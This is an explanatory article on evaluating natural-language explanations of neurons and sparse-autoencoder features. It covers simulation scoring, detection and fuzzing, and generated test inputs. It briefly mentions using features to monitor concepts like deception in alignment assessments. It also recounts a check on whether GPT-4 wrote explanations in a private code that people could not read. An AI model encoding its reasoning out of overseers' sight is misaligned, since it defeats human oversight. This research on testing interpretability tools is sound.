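# Testing neuron explanations with predicted activations and generated inputs

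## What a neuron explanation claims and how it can be tested

A neuron explanation is a short text that describes which inputs make a unit, a small part of a neural network, respond. The simplest unit is a single neuron, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word for any part of a network that turns an input into one number, called the unit's activation. A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), so each of its units has one activation per token. A unit "activates on" a token when that number is high or, in some studies, above zero.

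Many of the units that people now explain are not neurons. A neuron in a language model often activates in several unrelated contexts, which makes it hard to describe. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of many features, only a few of them active at once. Write $x$ for the list of numbers that makes up the internal state at one token. Feature $i$ then has the activation

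$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where training sets the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The SAE rebuilds an approximation of $x$ by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a charge on the total activation, and the charge pushes most features to zero on most tokens.

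Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They explained one feature as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost entirely on mentions of the bridge, and it also activates on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and various monuments. "The Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore a good explanation if it only needs to cover the feature's strongest activations, but it is too narrow if it must cover the weaker ones as well.

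Researchers have long named units after the inputs that activate them. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) cites a 1959 discovery in neuroscience, a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. For artificial networks, researchers developed activation maximization, which synthesizes an input that drives a unit's activation as high as possible. A person must still interpret the resulting picture. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to label and score units without that step. They collected images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and colours, compared the regions where a unit was strongly active with the regions marked for each of 1,197 concepts, and gave the unit the concept with the largest overlap. They noted that a unit could not score well if it tracked something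 outside the label set. Free-text explanations remove that restriction, but they also remove the ready-made labels used to check the match.

Language models now write these explanations in bulk. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. A year later, the research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. Written explanations are useful because people can't inspect millions of units by hand, but they can search the explanations for a word such as "deception" and then watch when the matching units activate. In early 2026, Anthropic used SAE features as one of its tools for investigating behaviour when it assessed the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

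Nobody reads 1.5 million explanations critically, and wrong ones are hard to spot by reading. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, warn that incorrect explanations can be intuitive and appealing, and that safety assessments or model edits based on them would inherit the error. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's explanations matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 GPT-2 neurons well but failed to capture that of the vast majority.

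### Too broad and too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues hold that an explanation should approximate, in terms a person can understand, the function from input to activation. An explanation is therefore useful to the extent that it predicts activations on inputs that were not used to write it. Testing on new inputs matters because the explainer, the model that writes the explanation, usually receives only a handful of the unit's strongest inputs. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes the format as a list of tokens, each paired with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Any competent summary of that list will fit it, so *NeuronScope* (2026) scores explanations only on held-out data, by the correlation between predicted and true activations.

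Huang and colleagues put the claim in a stricter form, as a statement that the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that fit the text. "All" and "only" can fail separately, and there is a standard measure for each. Let $F$ be the set of test inputs that fit the explanation and $A$ the set of test inputs that activate the unit. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap A|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap A|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|F \cap A|}{|F \cup A|}$$

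Precision is the share of inputs matching the explanation that also activate the unit, and it drops when the explanation is too broad. Recall is the share of activating inputs that match the explanation, and it drops when the explanation is too narrow. Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap score that Bau and colleagues used, drops in both cases.

Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six test images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on pets, here the two dogs and the cat.

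| Explanation | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" is a wrong explanation, but its recall is a perfect 3/3 because it fits every image that activates the neuron. Its precision is only 3/6 because it also fits the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the neuron. "Dog" fits two images, and both activate the neuron, so its precision is perfect, but its recall is 2/3 because it leaves out the cat. A researcher therefore needs recall to tell "dog" from "pet" and precision to tell "animal" from "pet".

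The correct explanation has the highest IoU here, but the ranking of the wrong ones depends on the test set. Removing the monkey and the flamingo raises the IoU of "animal" to 0.75, while "dog" stays at 0.67.

The scores also depend on the threshold for counting a neuron or feature as active. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, while Bau and colleagues counted only the top 0.5 percent. This choice determines whether "the Golden Gate Bridge" scores well as an explanation of the Golden Gate feature. With a high threshold, nearly everything that activates the feature concerns the bridge. But *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that by Anthropic's own ratings, the median text on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge. With a threshold of zero, recall is therefore about one half at best. Templeton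 and colleagues see this as a minor problem because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. One commenter under the post agreed that size matters and added that the small activations also affect the model, which an explanation of the largest ones leaves out. That seems right, and it makes "the Golden Gate Bridge" a poor account of the feature as a whole, though a good one of its largest activations.

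The literature uses the terms precision and recall inconsistently. Some authors treat the unit as a detector for the concept, rather than the explanation as a predictor of the unit, which swaps the two terms. What Templeton and colleagues call specificity (the concept is present when the feature is active) is recall here, and what they call sensitivity (the feature is active when the concept is present) is precision.

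### Why the strongest inputs are not a test

The quickest way to check an explanation is to see whether it describes the inputs with the highest activations. Most studies with human raters do this. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that it measures only recall, and only at the top of the activation range. Raters of the pets neuron would see two dogs and a cat but not the bear, so they would give "animal" full marks. Studies use this method partly because of cost, since having three raters label every image in a dataset costs about 600 dollars for a single explanation of a single neuron.

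The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly also depend on which collection of text is searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. Among questions from Quora, those that activated it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that open with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Across four collections, the neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

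In a control from the same study, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten top-activating sentences. Both found one for 20 of 25 neurons, but also for 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. They found one in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Random directions show patterns partly because BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A shared theme among the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron tracks that theme.

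Finally, a list of activating inputs leaves out similar inputs that fail to activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for such failures by giving a language model texts that activate an SAE feature, asking for ten more of the same kind, and counting how many of the new texts activate it. Of 1,347 features with high scores on a standard interpretability test, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation does not seem to be the reason, since human raters called 79 percent of the failed texts they saw indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of the texts that activated the feature. The method uses no explanation, so the failures come from the feature itself. But an explanation that accurately summarised the activating examples would still predict activations that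 do not occur.

### Two routes to inputs the explainer never saw

A researcher can test an explanation on existing inputs or on new inputs generated from it. Tian and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary.

To test an explanation on existing inputs, the researcher draws passages from a large collection and records the unit's activations on them. A second model then receives the passages and the explanation, but not the recorded activations, and predicts where the unit will activate. The score measures how well the predictions match the recorded activations. When the score is a correlation over tokens, the procedure is called simulation scoring.

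Researchers can also test an explanation with generated inputs. A model reads the explanation and writes inputs that should activate the unit, and the researchers run the network on them and measure the unit's activation. For example, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a Google model to write 40 sentences that should activate the unit and 40 that are unrelated to the explanation.

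Tests on generated inputs and tests on existing text catch different mistakes. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad. A generator using it will soon write something like "the bus will stop here", and the feature will stay at zero, which reveals the error. Existing text reveals it much more slowly, because every passage that activates the feature contains "stop" and a randomly drawn passage seldom does. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Every sentence a generator writes from it can activate the feature, giving perfect precision, without "won't stop" ever appearing. Finding this error requires checking existing text where the feature is active.

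Huang and colleagues calculate how slowly existing text can reveal an error in an explanation. For example, a neuron might activate only on "2000" but have the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If a share $p$ of passages contains "2001", the probability that at least one of five random passages contains it is $1-(1-p)^5$, or roughly $5p$ for small $p$. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", that probability is about 0.5%. Tests written from the explanation would mention 2001 about half the time.

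They used both methods in their own audit. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the explanation. They tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from the 0.6 percent with the best simulation scores, whose explanations should have been the most reliable. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", activated in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but did not activate in one about groceries on Thursday. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

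## Predicting activations from the explanation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the subject model (the one whose neurons are explained). GPT-4 was both the explainer, which writes the explanations, and the simulator, which predicts activations from them.

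### What the explainer receives

The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text. They found that GPT-4 wrote better explanations of a neuron from the excerpts that activated it most strongly than from random ones. Atkinson and Feucht recount this in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), their class notes on the team's paper.

According to Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 received the five excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, each 64 tokens long, with a number beside every token. To get these numbers, the researchers replaced negative activations with zero, scaled the rest to between 0 and 10, and rounded them. For example, if a neuron's highest activation is 6.2, an activation of 3.1 becomes a 5. For neurons that activated on fewer than 20 percent of tokens, the prompt listed only the tokens with non-zero values, so that the zeros did not obscure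 the few informative tokens.

Later pipelines changed the format and choice of excerpts. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that language models struggle with columns of tokens and numbers, so they showed the explainer ordinary text with double braces around the strongly activating tokens. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tried drawing excerpts from the whole range of activations instead of only the top. They report that this can make explanations too broad to be meaningful, whereas explanations written from only the strongest excerpts are specific but miss the weaker activations.

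### How the simulator predicts a number

The simulator's prompt contains the explanation, a few worked examples for other neurons, and a new excerpt with one token per line. A placeholder for the unknown activation follows each token.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. At each placeholder, the researchers look up the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10 and rescale them to add up to 1. The predicted activation for token $t$ is the average of the numbers, weighted by these probabilities:

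$$\hat a_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p_t(k)$$

Suppose GPT-4 gives a probability of 0.6 to "10", 0.3 to "8" and 0.1 to "0" at the token "Wednesday". The prediction is the weighted average, $6 + 2.4 + 0 = 8.4$. Averaging keeps information that a single best guess would lose. For example, a simulator that splits its probability about evenly between 0 and 10 predicts a value near 5.

Because the placeholders stand in for all the answers at once, GPT-4 needs to process an excerpt only once. Prompting it separately for each token would take 64 prompts per excerpt.

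This way of reading out predictions works only if the researcher can see the token probabilities, and Choi and colleagues note that most proprietary models do not provide them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) avoids the problem by having Google's Gemini Flash write its predictions as a list of numbers. Most models can do that, but the list shows only the model's final choice, not how uncertain it was.

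Researchers can read an open model's token probabilities, but a small model does not always rank a number among its most likely next tokens. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) ran the original procedure with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. In a trial on 100 excerpts, 21 failed because at some placeholder none of the eleven numbers was among the model's 20 most likely tokens. When Chen searched the 100 most likely tokens instead, only 88 of 11,590 excerpts failed.

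The predictions are on a scale from 0 to 10, not the neuron's own scale. Bills and colleagues therefore included a calibration step, which fits a straight line to convert the predictions to the neuron's scale. Calibration matters in ablation scoring, where researchers put the predicted values back into the network to see whether its output stays the same. It doesn't affect the simulation score, because rescaling the predictions leaves a correlation unchanged.

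### The simulation score

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between true activations $a_t$ and predicted activations $\hat a_t$, taken over all tokens of all test excerpts together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true activations, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

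For example, take a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" and the text "See you Wednesday evening then". The true activations on the five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 1, 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. The true activations average 1.8 and the predictions average 2. Subtracting the averages and multiplying token by token gives a numerator of 62. The two sums of squares are 48.8 and 80, so

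$$r = \frac{62}{\sqrt{48.8 \times 80}} \approx 0.99$$

The table shows what happens when the predictions change.

| Predictions | $r$ |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0.99 |
| 0, 0, 20, 0, 0 (all doubled) | 0.99 |
| 3, 3, 13, 3, 3 (all raised by 3) | 0.99 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10, 0 ("evening" marked too) | 0.71 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 (wrong token) | −0.29 |

Doubling every prediction doubles both the numerator and the denominator, and raising every prediction by 3 also raises the average by 3, so neither changes the result. For the same reason, calibration has no effect, as Chen points out, provided the fitted line slopes upward. Ignoring scale is reasonable because the explanation "days of the week" doesn't specify whether the neuron's activation on "Wednesday" should be 8 or 80, and the score should not depend on guessing it.

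Stretching some parts of the scale more than others does affect the score. If the true activations are 0, 1, 2 and the predictions are their squares (0, 1, 4), the order is correct but the correlation drops to 0.96.

### Top-and-random sampling

Test excerpts drawn at random usually don't activate the feature, which leaves nothing to predict. According to Paulo and colleagues, an SAE feature is active in fewer than 0.01 percent of passages, so five random passages would include an active one less than 0.05 percent of the time. If the feature is inactive throughout the test, all true activations are zero, and the correlation score is undefined because its denominator is zero.

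Scores are usually computed with top-and-random sampling, which mixes five of the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly with five random ones, though Bills and colleagues did compute scores on random excerpts alone. Paulo and colleagues say that top-and-random sampling reduces noise with little compute but introduces some bias. The top excerpts ensure that the simulator has strong activations to predict, and the random ones lower the scores of explanations so broad that they fit almost any text.

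Five random excerpts can catch an explanation like "common English words", but they will usually miss one that is only slightly too broad. In the "2000 and 2001" example from Huang and colleagues, the explanation can get a perfect score whenever none of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, this happens in about 99.5 percent of tests.

Even if the test included "2001", the result would barely change. Suppose that each of the five strongest excerpts contains "2000" once, with an activation of 10, and that one random excerpt contains "2001", where the simulator wrongly predicts 10. The simulator is then right on 639 of 640 tokens, and the score is still 0.91. The test would need about 690 random excerpts to have an even chance of including "2001", so adding random excerpts helps only slowly.

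The OpenAI team ran into this problem. According to the paper's credits, Leo Gao discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

### Results for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700. OpenAI said most of these well-explained neurons were "not very interesting" and that GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting ones.

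Typical neurons scored far lower. In a random sample of 400, Chen found a mean score of 0.16 and a median of 0.10. Because the score is a correlation, its square gives the share of the variation in activations that the predictions account for after the best rescaling. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 64 percent, and a score of 0.16 to less than 3 percent.

Scores fell in deeper layers of GPT-2 XL and fell sharply for larger subject models. They rose slowly with explainer size. Human contractors wrote better explanations than GPT-4. GPT-4 was also below human level as a simulator, according to Atkinson and Feucht.

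The researchers also considered whether GPT-4 might be writing explanations in a kind of private code that only GPT-4 could use to predict activations and that wouldn't inform a person. To check, they had people judge the explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. A private code is therefore unlikely to account for the high scores in general, though this doesn't show that any particular explanation is right.

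The scores are low partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore looked for mixtures of neurons that are easier to explain. They started from a random mixture, had GPT-4 explain it and predict its activations, and then adjusted the mixture so that its true activations moved closer to the predictions. After repeated rounds in layer 10, the average score was 0.72, compared with 0.15 for that layer's individual neurons. The comparison favours the mixtures, because the procedure optimised them for this score. But it shows that GPT-4 can write and use explanations that score well when the unit is easy enough to explain.

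### Replacing GPT-4 as the simulator

A low score can also come from a poor simulator. To separate the simulator's errors from the explanation's, a researcher can change the simulator while keeping the explanations and test excerpts fixed. Chen did this in 2026 for the sample of 400 neurons. The main replacement was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of answers supplied by the user instead of generating text. For each token, Jev chose among ten levels, from "nothing to do with the description" to "the strongest possible instance". As a control, Chen also ran simulators with shuffled explanations, so that each neuron was paired with an explanation written for another neuron.

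| Simulator | Mean score | With shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.160 | not tested |
| Jev, one question per token | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original procedure | 0.125 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one question per token | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-8B, one question per token | 0.072 | 0.030 |

The shuffled explanations score close to zero, so most of Jev's score depends on having the right explanation. Unshuffled, the same explanations score from 0.07 to 0.20 depending on the simulator and the procedure, so scores from different simulators can't be compared directly. Llama's score nearly halves when the procedure changes from the original one to separate questions.

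Jev's lead over GPT-4 is small, and it disappears when the correlation uses only the order of the activations (0.074 for Jev and 0.083 for GPT-4). If GPT-4's mistakes as a simulator were the main reason for the low scores of 2023, a better simulator should have raised them much further. The explanations and the neurons themselves are more likely causes. But Chen did not run any of the leading proprietary language models of 2026, so a much better simulator may exist. The test excerpts are also imperfect, since rules that ignore the explanation can beat GPT-4 on them.

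Jev also scored about 0.18 when it could choose between only two levels, "the described thing" or not. A simulator's score on these neurons therefore comes mostly from telling active tokens from inactive ones, and predicting how active they are adds little.

Scores are higher on newer material. For 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small, Chen cut 64-token passages from web text, half around an activation and half at random. Jev averaged 0.33 with the real explanations and 0.01 with shuffled ones. Llama-3.1-8B, using the original procedure, averaged 0.19 with the real explanations and 0.02 with shuffled ones.

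### Training a simulator

Prompting a large model for every explanation is expensive, especially when a researcher wants to score many candidates and keep the best. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, found it too slow for this purpose because only a large model could do the task from a prompt alone, and the placeholders and worked examples made the prompts long. They trained a small model to do the task instead.

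Their simulator is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that takes a neuron's description and a passage and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Ideally, it would learn from accurate descriptions, but people would have to write those by hand, so the team trained it in two stages. First, they paired passages with randomly chosen candidate descriptions from the explainer for about 2,100 neurons, and trained an initial simulator on the neurons' true activations. They then used this simulator to rank the candidate descriptions for 2,000 newly sampled neurons, and trained the final simulator on the top-ranked description of each.

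The simulator lets researchers compare candidate descriptions of the same neuron. For one neuron in the last layer, the explainer produced five candidates from excerpts in English, Russian and Italian. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, a description about capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28, and a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The simulator was cheap enough for the researchers to generate 25 candidates for the positive activations and 25 for the negative activations of each of the 458,752 neurons in their subject model. The whole procedure cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total.

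The selected descriptions had an average score of 0.61, while descriptions by human experts averaged 0.55. This apparent reversal of the 2023 result comes from a comparison that favours the machine-written descriptions. The simulator selected the best of 25 descriptions and then also scored it, while the human descriptions were not selected this way. Testing on new passages does not remove this advantage, because a description may suit the way the simulator predicts activations on any passage.

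A simulator trained on data from thousands of real neurons may correctly predict the activations that tend to go with a vague phrase, even if a person could not infer them from the phrase. A high score then shows that the description is useful to that simulator, but not necessarily that it is a good explanation for people.

### Simulation for images

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, say that a simulator should predict what a person would predict and should be a different model from the explainer. If one model does both jobs, it can misunderstand a concept in the same way both times, and a wrong explanation will then score well.

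Their own simulator is for neurons in image models. It uses SigLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase matches an image. Oikarinen and Weng convert this match into a probability that the concept is present, using two constants that they fitted to images with human labels. An explanation can be a single concept or a weighted list of concepts $c_i$ with weights $w_i$, and the predicted activation on an image $x$ is

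$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

One of their explanations begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If SigLIP gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "ski", 0.1 for "sled" and 0 for "snowmobile", these three terms predict an activation of $2.34 + 0.20 = 2.54$. The score is again the correlation between the predicted and true activations, over images not used to write the explanation.

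The test uses images from the whole range of activations instead of a mix of the strongest and random ones. Oikarinen and Weng justify this by switching off neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50 one at a time and measuring how much its predictions changed on each image. The 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly, out of 50,000, accounted for only 0.26 percent of its total effect. The strongest tenth accounted for 31 percent, and the strongest half for 77 percent. A neuron can also respond to different things at weaker activations. One responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so an explanation based on its strongest images would miss the dog-like animals.

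SigLIP makes such a large test practical because it needs to process each image only once, and the researcher can then compare that image with any number of phrases. But the simulator predicts one number for a whole image, so it can't test a claim about where in the image the neuron responds. A correct explanation would also get a low score if it involved a concept that SigLIP doesn't recognise.

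The method is still in use. *LINE* (2026) scores its explanations with the same SigLIP model. *DUNE* (2026) uses a smaller SigLIP2 model to choose one concept per unit and a larger SigLIP2 model to test it. The two models are separate, as Oikarinen and Weng recommend, but they belong to the same family and may well share some errors.

### Detection and fuzzing

For text, researchers have mostly saved money by making the simulator's task easier. Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation only needs to work as a yes-or-no classifier. Because SAE features are rarely active, most of the variation in a feature's activations comes from whether it is active. A simulator that predicts the feature's average non-zero activation when it expects the feature to be active, and zero otherwise, would capture most of that variation. Jev's result with two levels agrees with this, although it comes from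 neurons rather than SAE features.

In detection, a language model (the scorer) receives the explanation and a few whole passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. EleutherAI sorted each feature's activating passages into ten groups by strength, took five from each group, and added 20 random passages that don't activate the feature. The scorer classified these passages in mixed batches of five. Its score is the balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on inactive ones, and guessing gives 0.5.

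Fuzzing tests explanations on individual tokens. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the explanation. In EleutherAI's version, all 70 passages activate the feature. In 50 of them, the marked tokens are the ones that activate it, and in the other 20, they are randomly chosen tokens that do not.

The two tests are most useful together. For the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad. The scorer can still do well at fuzzing, because it only has to check whether the marks are on "stop". Detection is harder if some of the inactive passages also contain "stop", since the explanation gives no way to distinguish them from the active ones. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score therefore suggests that the explanation has the right token but leaves out the context the feature depends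 on.

EleutherAI measured the cost of scoring five passages in July 2024:

| Test | Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Price per million features (GPT-4o mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection or fuzzing | 778 | 12 | $125 |
| Simulation | 24,075 | 1,598 | $4,700 |

The gap is partly because EleutherAI had the model write out every simulated prediction in a structured format. The saving is smaller with the original procedure, which reads all predictions from one pass. Chen cites estimates by Paulo and colleagues that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $3,600 by simulation and $588 by detection, a factor of about six.

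An explanation can pass detection by naming the general topic of a passage, because the scorer doesn't have to find the right token. Neither test accounts for how strong an activation is. Zhang and Wang include strength through a ranking task, in which the scorer orders three inputs, one each with low, medium and high activation.

The average of a feature's detection and fuzzing scores correlates at 0.61 with its simulation score, so these two tests, which need less compute, often rank explanations differently from simulation. Prompt wording may also affect scores. The detection prompt in *DLM-Scope* (2026) includes an instruction for the scorer not to be "overly specific" in interpreting the explanation, which favours broad readings.

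The difficulty of fuzzing depends heavily on how the wrongly marked passages are chosen. EleutherAI suspected that its task was too hard after its scorer almost completely failed to spot them. Chen used fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, where the wrong marks are in passages that do not activate the feature at all. A passage about an unrelated subject is easy to reject wherever the marks are, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly rejected 97 percent of the wrongly marked passages in these tests.

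Neither test is likely to catch an explanation that is slightly too broad. For the neuron that activates only on "2000", detection with 20 random inactive passages would include "2001" about 2 percent of the time. EleutherAI's version of fuzzing has no inactive passages, so "2001" could appear only in a passage that also contains "2000", and fuzzing would still have to mark it.

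## Writing test sentences from the explanation

Existing text rarely contains the inputs that would expose a slightly wrong explanation, so some researchers write test inputs from the explanation itself. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for this, Summarize and Score (SASC). SASC both writes and tests explanations, and it works on any function that turns a text into one number. A neuron in a language model has a separate activation for each token, so the researcher first has to combine them, for example by averaging.

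### Summarize and score

SASC starts with short phrases, usually three words long, from a large collection of text. It measures the unit's response to every distinct phrase and keeps the 50 that produce the highest responses. GPT-3 then receives 30 of the 50, chosen at random, and names their common theme. The random choice keeps the explanation from depending too heavily on the top phrases. GPT-3 produces five candidate explanations in this way.

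To test a candidate, GPT-3 writes ten sentences that are similar to the concept and ten that are not. The score compares the unit's average response to the two sets:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean } f(\text{related}) - \text{mean } f(\text{unrelated})}{\sigma_f}$$

Here $f$ is the unit's response to a text, and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of its responses to the original collection. Suppose $\sigma_f$ is 2 and the candidate is "food preparation". If the average response is 5 for sentences about food preparation and 1 for unrelated ones, the score is $(5-1)/2 = 2$ standard deviations. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

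The score reflects precision much more than recall. For a unit that responds to all kinds of food preparation, "slicing vegetables" may score as well as the correct explanation. The summarizing step also can't identify a pattern that depends on a longer context than its three-word phrases provide, and it is unlikely to produce a mathematical explanation if the collection contains no mathematics.

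### Units with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real neuron in advance, so Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial units with known explanations. Each unit has a keyphrase, such as "sarcasm" or "sports news". An embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together, and the unit responds more strongly the closer the input is to its keyphrase. SASC had to recover the keyphrase from the responses alone.

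The researchers compared the full method with a version that summarized the top phrases but skipped the scoring step:

| Setting | Correct with scoring | Correct without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 88% | 75% |
| Restricted corpus | 67% | 54% |
| Noisy responses | 68% | 46% |

In the default setting, the phrases came from a dataset on the unit's own topic. In the restricted setting, they came from one of the 54 datasets chosen at random, which might contain little about the topic. In the noisy setting, the researchers added random noise to the unit's responses, with a standard deviation three times that of the responses.

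Scoring helped most in the noisy setting, where it raised accuracy by 22 percentage points. Noise puts irrelevant phrases among the top 50, so more of the five candidates are wrong, and the generated sentences help to reject them. But the researchers added noise only while SASC was collecting phrases, so the scoring step used clean responses. These would not be available if the unit itself were noisy.

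In all three settings, explanations with higher scores were more likely to be correct. This matters more in practice than the 88 percent, because a researcher explaining a real neuron can judge the explanation only by its score.

The artificial units are easier to explain than many real ones because they respond to the general topic of a text, which is easy to see from a list of top phrases. The marking was also lenient. The researchers searched each explanation for keywords and then corrected the errors by hand, and they used the same keyword list for the "grammatical" unit as for the "ungrammatical" one. The 88 percent therefore mostly measures how often SASC finds the right topic. It is weak evidence of how SASC would do on a neuron that activates on "stop" only after "don't".

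### A comparison with human explanations

Singh and colleagues also used SASC to explain BERT's transformer factors, which resemble SAE features. The factors come from a dictionary of 1,500 directions that earlier researchers had trained so that combinations of them approximate BERT's internal states. Those researchers had explained some factors by hand, which gave 31 pairs of human and SASC explanations to compare.

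The SASC explanation scored higher in 19 of the 31 pairs, or 61 percent. If each comparison were a coin toss, 19 or more wins would happen about 14 percent of the time. SASC also had an advantage because it picked its explanation from five candidates using the same score that decided the comparison.

The average scores were 1.6 standard deviations for SASC and 1.0 for the human explanations, but two factors, on which SASC scored 11.19 and 9.83, account for the whole difference. Without them, SASC averages 0.99, slightly below the human average of 1.11 on the same 29 factors.

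One of the two high scores may even be evidence for the human explanation. The human annotators described the factor as responding to consecutive nouns in an enumeration, and their explanation scored −0.83. SASC's explanation was "different aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history, and technology". A model writing similar phrases may well produce lists of nouns. The human explanation could therefore be right and have scored low because GPT-3 did not know how to write examples from the words "Consecutive of noun (Enumerating)".

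Wording has a large effect in other pairs too. For one factor, the human explanation was "left. Verb. leaving, exiting" and SASC's was "leaving or being left". These mean nearly the same thing, but the human explanation scored 4.44 and SASC's scored 0.90. GPT-3 probably used the word "left" more often when the explanation began with it. The score depends on the sentences a particular model writes from an explanation, and two explanations with the same meaning can lead to different sentences.

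Singh and colleagues also checked the explanations without generating any text. They trained simple classifiers on the factors and looked at the 25 factors with the most weight in each. In the classifier that sorts news by topic, 96 percent of these factors had an explanation relevant to the task, such as "professional sports teams", compared with 44 percent for the sentiment of film reviews and 35 percent for emotions in tweets. This supports SASC's explanations of topical factors, but it's much weaker evidence for its other explanations.

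### Explanations as sets of strings

SASC tests whether sentences that fit the explanation activate a unit more than other sentences do. Huang and colleagues wanted to count how often an explanation is wrong, which requires knowing exactly which inputs it covers, so they treat an explanation as a set of strings. For example, the set for "years between 2000 and 2003" contains "2000", "2003" and "the year before 2002". Such a set is usually infinite because there is always another way to refer to the same thing, so a test can use only a finite sample.

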